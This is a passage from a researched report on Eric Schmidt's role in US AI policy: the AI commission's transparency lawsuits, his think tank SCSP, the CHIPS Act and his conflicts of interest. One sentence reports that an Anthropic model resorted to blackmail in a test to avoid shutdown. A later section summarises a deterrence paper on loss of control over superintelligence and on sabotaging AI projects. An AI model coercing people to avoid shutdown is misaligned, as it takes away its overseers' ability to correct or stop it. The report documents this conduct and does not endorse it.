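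The first dispute was over FOIA, which requires agencies to release existing records on request. The government argued that the commission was not an agency. On 3 December 2019, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it was, writing that "Congress could have hardly been clearer" (McFadden, 2019). He relied mainly on the wording of two laws. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch," and Congress had set up the commission "in the executive branch" as an "independent establishment."

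He saw another sign in the same defense act, which also created a commission on cyberspace and explicitly exempted it from FOIA. Congress therefore knew how to write such an exemption but had not written one for the AI commission.

The government's lawyers relied on *Soucie v. David*, a 1971 case in which an appeals court asked whether a White House office had substantial independent authority. They said the AI commission had none, since it only gave advice. McFadden compared the government's invitation to ignore the plain text to "a stranger offering candy to a child." He said the test now matters only for units inside the White House, and the commission was not one.

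The next dispute was over FACA, the law that requires federal advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records. After losing on FOIA, the government argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee.

On 1 June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument as well. Federal law has two definitions of an agency. The older one, which FACA uses, covers only bodies with substantial independent authority. Congress widened the definition in 1974, but only for FOIA. The commission had no such authority, so McFadden held that it met only the wider definition. It could therefore be an agency under FOIA and an advisory committee under FACA.

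EPIC had also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on how agencies behave. McFadden dismissed those claims because that law, too, uses the older definition.

### What the lawsuit opened

The commission began handing over records on 28 January 2020, and in March the court ordered it to process 800 pages a month. The commissioners held their first public meeting on 20 July 2020 and approved a set of recommendations. They approved the final report in public on 1 March 2021. In July 2021, EPIC and the commission settled the last part of the case, which was over EPIC's legal fees.

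The commissioners first asked for public comments at the end of May 2020, three days before the FACA ruling. By March, they had already held more than 200 closed meetings with technology companies, defense contractors and others, according to EPIC. They had also finished their interim report and their first memo of draft legislation. EPIC responded to the request for comments by calling for binding legal limits on AI. The commissioners did not adopt these limits, but they did recommend softer safeguards, such as risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI systems.

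According to the released records, an aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, sent Schmidt a draft bill on 17 April 2019. Schumer asked for Schmidt's thoughts in a note that ended "Your friend, Chuck." The bill would have spent $100 billion over five years on ten technologies, with AI first on the list, and supported start-up companies.

On 12 May Schmidt asked the commission's staff for a written response he could send. In the emails, which the commission released in December 2020, Schmidt and Bajraktari agreed to have one ready by the next day. "Lets see if we can help them with priorities," Schmidt wrote.

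As EPIC concluded, the emails prove a close relationship with members of Congress. But advising Congress was the commission's job, and its staff were courting Republicans too. An aide to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, offered to gather 70 to 100 Senate policy staffers for a briefing on AI. The Schumer exchange differs because the senator sent his draft to Schmidt through Schmidt's private staff, and Schmidt himself invested in AI start-ups.

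### Schmidt's reply

Schmidt declined to speak to Guyer. In a July 2023 statement for the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, a spokesperson said that Schmidt had volunteered his time to government committees under both parties and had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements." The spokesperson described him as one of many successful executives trying to fix America's shortcomings in technology.

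The need for expertise is a fair point. In 2018 many of the people who had built large AI systems worked for a handful of companies or owned shares in them, and a commission without any of them would have known less about AI. But this is a stronger argument for making such people members than for making one of them chair. Compliance with the disclosure rules would show that Schmidt had told ethics officials about his interests, but not that he stepped aside when he should have. Outsiders cannot check either point while his disclosure form is confidential.

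Neither EPIC nor the Tech Transparency Project reports that any authority found an ethics violation by Schmidt, though both would have had good reason to publicize one. McFadden's rulings against the commission concerned its secrecy, not Schmidt's investments. The closest thing to official criticism involved Schmidt's leadership of the Defense Innovation Board. According to the Tech Transparency Project, at least one government ethics official was reportedly concerned about his role in suggesting technologies and vendors to the Pentagon while he held that post.

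## From the commission to a private think tank and later influence

On 5 October 2021, four days after the commission closed, Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organization to carry on its work. SCSP was set up to make recommendations on keeping the United States competitive as AI changed its security, economy and society. Many of the commission's people joined him there.

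### The people and the money

Schmidt headed the new body and Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, became its chief executive, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Robert Work, former under secretary of defense Michèle Flournoy and former deputy national security adviser Nadia Schadlow joined the board. The last member was Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission. In an interview transcript from the Washington think tank FDD (2023), Schmidt recalled that Thornberry was among those who asked him to take that job. He said the feeling at the time was that AI was coming and "Washington knew nothing about it."

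SCSP's *Who We Are* listed 44 staff members below its leadership in 2026, about twice as many as the commission had. Twelve of them had worked for the commission, including its chief of staff, its general counsel and two of its directors of legislative affairs. SCSP's list of current and former expert advisers includes five former commissioners and James Langevin, who had championed the commission's proposals in the House.

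Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down* (2021) reported that Schmidt committed his own money to the project. Winters identifies the funder as the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. SCSP's launch announcement describes the organization as a private foundation and a subsidiary of the "Schmidt Innovation Fund," which appears to be the same fund.

Schmidt took the idea for the think tank from the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. That project brought together prominent thinkers to study the country's main problems during the Cold War. Kissinger, who had recently written a book with Schmidt, endorsed Schmidt's version. In both projects, a wealthy man paid experts to write advice that officials did not have to follow.

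### What the law requires of each body

| | The commission | SCSP |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Congress | Schmidt |
| Main funding | Pentagon budget | Schmidt's foundation |
| Meetings | FACA required public notice and, with exceptions, open doors | May meet in private |
| Records | Anyone could request them under FOIA | No public right to request them |
| Chair's finances | Confidential report to ethics officials, and a ban on joining some decisions | No federal ethics rules for the role, though tax law bars self-dealing with a foundation |
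| End date | Set by Congress | None |

FOIA and FACA do not apply to SCSP because it is neither a federal agency nor a government advisory committee. The public can still read the annual tax returns that private foundations publish and ask agencies for their correspondence with SCSP. Tax law restricts lobbying by private foundations but lets them publish nonpartisan research.

SCSP's chief of staff, Angela Ponmakha, had been responsible for the commission's compliance with FACA. Sixteen months after a judge ruled that FACA covered the commission, she and her colleagues could do similar work without those duties. This does not mean Schmidt founded SCSP to escape the law, since the commission was due to expire anyway and most Washington think tanks operate under the same rules as SCSP. But few think tanks begin with a former federal commission's leaders, staff and contacts in Congress.

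Schmidt's business interests have continued to overlap with his policy work. A drone company he backs was among the winners of a Pentagon competition, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

The biggest law Schmidt helped promote was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It provided $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, plus a 25 percent tax credit for companies that invest in chip plants. It also authorized other science spending, including $10 billion for regional technology hubs, but Congress still had to appropriate that money.

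The science half grew out of the Endless Frontier Act, which Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Ro Khanna introduced in 2020. The act built on the $100 billion draft that Schumer had sent Schmidt a year earlier, and Schumer said publicly that he had "received input" from Schmidt. The bill died in committee, and its sponsors introduced a new version in April 2021. The Senate passed that version in June as part of a larger bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act. The House passed its own version in February 2022, and Congress agreed on a final text in late July.

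The chip subsidies originated separately, in the CHIPS for America Act, which Congress included in the fiscal 2021 NDAA without funding them. The Tech Transparency Project's 2023 investigation is the most detailed account of Schmidt's part, but it treats the subsidies as a core provision of the Endless Frontier Act and so links him more closely to their origin than the evidence supports.

The investigation does document a long campaign by Schmidt himself:

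- **April 2021:** He and a group of former national security leaders wrote to President Biden, asking him to support the Endless Frontier Act and fund the chip industry.
- **June 2021:** The day after the Senate vote, he and Work urged Congress to finish the job.
- **July 2021:** He told Nikkei Asia that the commission had "played a big role" in getting the bill through the Senate.
- **February 2022:** He signed a letter to congressional leaders listing his priorities for the final bill.
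- **March 2022:** Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo picked him for a panel of national security experts who were pushing for the bill.
- **June and July 2022:** He argued for it in the *Wall Street Journal*, first in an op-ed with Graham Allison and then in a letter to the editor.

Schmidt and his wife gave Schumer and Khanna the maximum legal contribution in three of four election cycles, and Schmidt also gave more than $3 million to a political committee tied to Schumer.

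Other people did much of the remaining work. Senator Michael Bennet said his amendments drew on the commission's recommendations. Gilman Louie, a former commissioner, argued for chip funding at a Brookings event and before a Senate subcommittee. By the time he testified, he was president of America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund that an employee of Schmidt Futures had incorporated in September 2021. A press release that the fund later removed listed Schmidt among its directors and "anchor funders." The fund paid a law firm at least $140,000 in lobbying fees in 2022, but a spokesperson said it "did not lobby" for the act's passage. The Tech Transparency Project calls these people Schmidt's "proxies." It documents their ties to him and their support for the same law, but doesn't show that he told them what to do.

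It is hard to say how much difference Schmidt made. The commission's report "heavily influenced" the bill, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), and Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council told the magazine that Schmidt had "wielded a ton of influence" over technology policy toward China. But chipmakers wanted the subsidies too, and a global chip shortage had given politicians in both parties a reason to act. Schmidt had also asked the Senate for a 40 percent tax credit, but Congress approved only 25 percent.

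### The semiconductor holdings

Schmidt had money in the semiconductor industry, which he wanted the government to support. The Tech Transparency Project found that the Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in Nvidia, Micron, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), NXP and ON Semiconductor. Tomorrow Ventures, an investment firm Schmidt founded, held nearly a million shares in Navitas Semiconductor. Less than three weeks after Biden signed the act, Steel Perlot, a company Schmidt chaired, joined a $4 million funding round for the chip start-up Ingonyama.

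These interests differ a good deal. A family foundation must spend its money on charity, so a rise in Micron's share price would not make Schmidt richer. A small chip-design start-up may gain little from factory subsidies. Micron and TSMC gained most clearly, since the Commerce Department awarded each of them more than $6 billion under the act in 2024. America's Frontier Fund said in 2023 that it had neither applied for nor received money from the act, but did not say whether companies it backed might apply.

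Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had complied with all disclosure requirements, the same answer given to questions about his time on the commission. That does not address the most awkward fact in the investigation, which is that Schmidt called the legislation "vital" in a July 2022 letter to the *Wall Street Journal* without mentioning his financial interest in it. The paper's readers could not have seen any forms he had filed with the government, but he could have disclosed the interest in a sentence of the letter.

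### Money and access at the White House science office

Schmidt Futures indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff while he worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he later became chief of staff. It had similar arrangements for other employees there. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. Winters cites a March 2022 Politico investigation for all of this. Two more officials worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center whose board Schmidt chaired.

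Eric Lander, who led the office until early 2022, was an old ally of Schmidt. In July 2021 Schmidt Futures invited Lander and his family to Schmidt's annual retreat in Montana and offered them seats on a chartered jet. Lander's spokesperson said that he repaid all applicable expenses and that White House lawyers approved the travel. Emails in the Tech Transparency Project's investigation show that on the retreat's first full day, Louie discussed the future America's Frontier Fund with Chris McGuire, another official from the office, who had previously worked for the commission. The fund said that neither Louie nor its other founder attended the retreat.

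The salaries are a more direct form of influence than an op-ed because they affected who worked in the office. Outside funding can bring in scientists whom the government could not otherwise afford. But the arrangement was risky because the office advised the president on technologies in which Schmidt invested. Neither Winters nor the Tech Transparency Project identifies a decision that an official made in return for the money.

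### Another commission and more testimony

Schmidt also returned to official advisory work as a member, rather than chair, of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in the fiscal 2022 NDAA. In April 2025 the commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years to keep the United States ahead of China in biotechnology. The AI commission had also been created through an NDAA and had also called for more federal spending to compete with China.

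He also kept testifying to Congress. The witness biography *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* introduced him at a House hearing on AI on 8 March 2023. In April 2025 he spoke to another House committee about the electricity AI would need. His public service had become a credential for his private work. His biography for the 2025 hearing, *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, lists both of his government chairmanships but none of his investments, so lawmakers who relied on it would not have learned about his financial stake in AI.

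### SCSP's reports and expo

SCSP published its first big report on 12 September 2022. Schmidt and Work presented it to reporters that day, according to a transcript in Cyber Media Forum's *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board of Advisors, and Robert Work* (2022). Work had to start alone because Schmidt was still flying back from an unannounced trip to Ukraine.

In May 2024 SCSP published a broader strategy, *Vision for Competitiveness*. It described China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors" and called for American leadership in six fields: AI, biotechnology, advanced networks, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. It proposed a national effort to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can match people across most kinds of thinking. It recommended regulating only high-risk uses of AI, but supported investment in preventing misuse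 and making AI systems follow their developers' intentions.

SCSP's yearly AI+ Expo in Washington reaches a much bigger audience. Sharon Goldman, who attended the June 2025 event, heard military leaders discuss Ukrainian drone attacks and procurement experts discuss how the Pentagon could buy technology faster. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington* that nobody there worried about copyright, or about a new Anthropic model that, in a test, had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The expo lets companies show their products to the officials who may buy them. The same week, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accused AI companies of using subsidies and public contracts to reduce their business risk.

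The third expo ran from 7 to 9 May 2026, and SCSP expected 20,000 people. The advertised speakers included the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the acting labor secretary, and executives from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Exhibitors included Microsoft, Meta and the Department of Defense, according to George Washington University (GW), which also exhibited. A press release from SCSP (2026) announced that Google had returned as a sponsor, so Schmidt's former company now helps pay for his think tank's main public event.

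SCSP was still active in December 2026. In *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026), Bajraktari revisited the 1945 report that gave the Endless Frontier Act its name. In that report, the engineer Vannevar Bush wanted the government to fund research, universities to make discoveries and industry to apply them. Bajraktari argued that this division of labor no longer works, because companies own the most advanced tools and AI is changing how scientists make discoveries.

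Schmidt probably still chairs SCSP, but the sources conflict. A May 2026 copy of SCSP's team page names him as chair, as does a July copy of an undated speaker page, Aspen Security Forum's *Eric Schmidt*. ITHome called him the former chair in June, but the same article seems to have confused the 2025 and 2026 expos. A 2026 biography, Milken Institute's *Eric Schmidt*, introduces him as SCSP's founder and as chair and chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space, which fits either account.

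### Who should regulate AI

In 2021 Schmidt favored waiting before regulating AI, and he still did after ChatGPT made the technology famous. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed the pause because it would benefit China.

That May, Schmidt told NBC that early government rules tend to be too restrictive and that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," Fortune reported. He preferred an agreement among the leading companies to avoid a "race to the bottom," and international agreement on how to prevent the worst behavior.

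This partly continued the commission's approach, which had favored risk assessments and audits over binding limits. SCSP had taken a similar position by April 2022, when Winters criticized one of its blog posts for attributing protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling." But Schmidt's claim about outsiders is hard to reconcile with the commission's work. Its members wanted the government to train technologists and audit its own AI systems, which makes sense only if people outside the industry can learn to judge the technology. A voluntary agreement is also weak because any company that breaks it can get ahead of those that comply.

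In October 2023, Schmidt co-authored *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* with Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023). It called for a new body to inform policymakers and the public about AI safety. His other co-authors included Jason Matheny, a former commissioner, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The body would advise rather than regulate, so the proposal did not contradict Schmidt's objection to early rules.

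SCSP has since proposed a larger role for government. Earlier in his 2026 series, Bajraktari argued that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should become the country's hub for measuring AI and setting AI standards.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Schmidt broke most clearly with the commission in March 2025, in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against a new Manhattan Project, Nolan reported, referring to the secret American program to build the atomic bomb.

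*Superintelligence Strategy* applies reasoning similar to nuclear deterrence. A country that alone controlled a superintelligence might dominate every other country, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop it before it succeeded. They could hack the project, corrupt its training or, as a last resort, attack its data centers. If every major power knows this, none should risk trying to gain sole control. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction."

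The idea depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time and being able to stop it. Nuclear missiles are visible and their effects are well understood, but a company can improve an AI system inside an ordinary data center, and nobody agrees on how much progress would justify an attack. A government might strike too early out of fear, or too late because it missed the signs. A supporter of the idea could reply that large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity, but that reply is weaker for a sudden advance in software.

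The rest of their strategy is much closer to the commission's. They wanted to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI systems away from terrorists and hostile states, and to make more chips in the United States. They added the claim that trying too hard to win could provoke an attack. Only ten months earlier, SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* had cited the Manhattan Project as a model of national effort and called on the country to win the race to AGI.

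Schmidt has not settled on one of these positions. His call to Congress a month later to "get there first" conflicts with the paper, since rivals would sabotage a country close to superintelligence. In a March 2026 interview (The Singju Post, 2026), he discussed competition with China over robots and a 92-gigawatt energy problem for American data centers. He also described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI could begin improving itself within a few years, and called for human values and political will to guide the technology.
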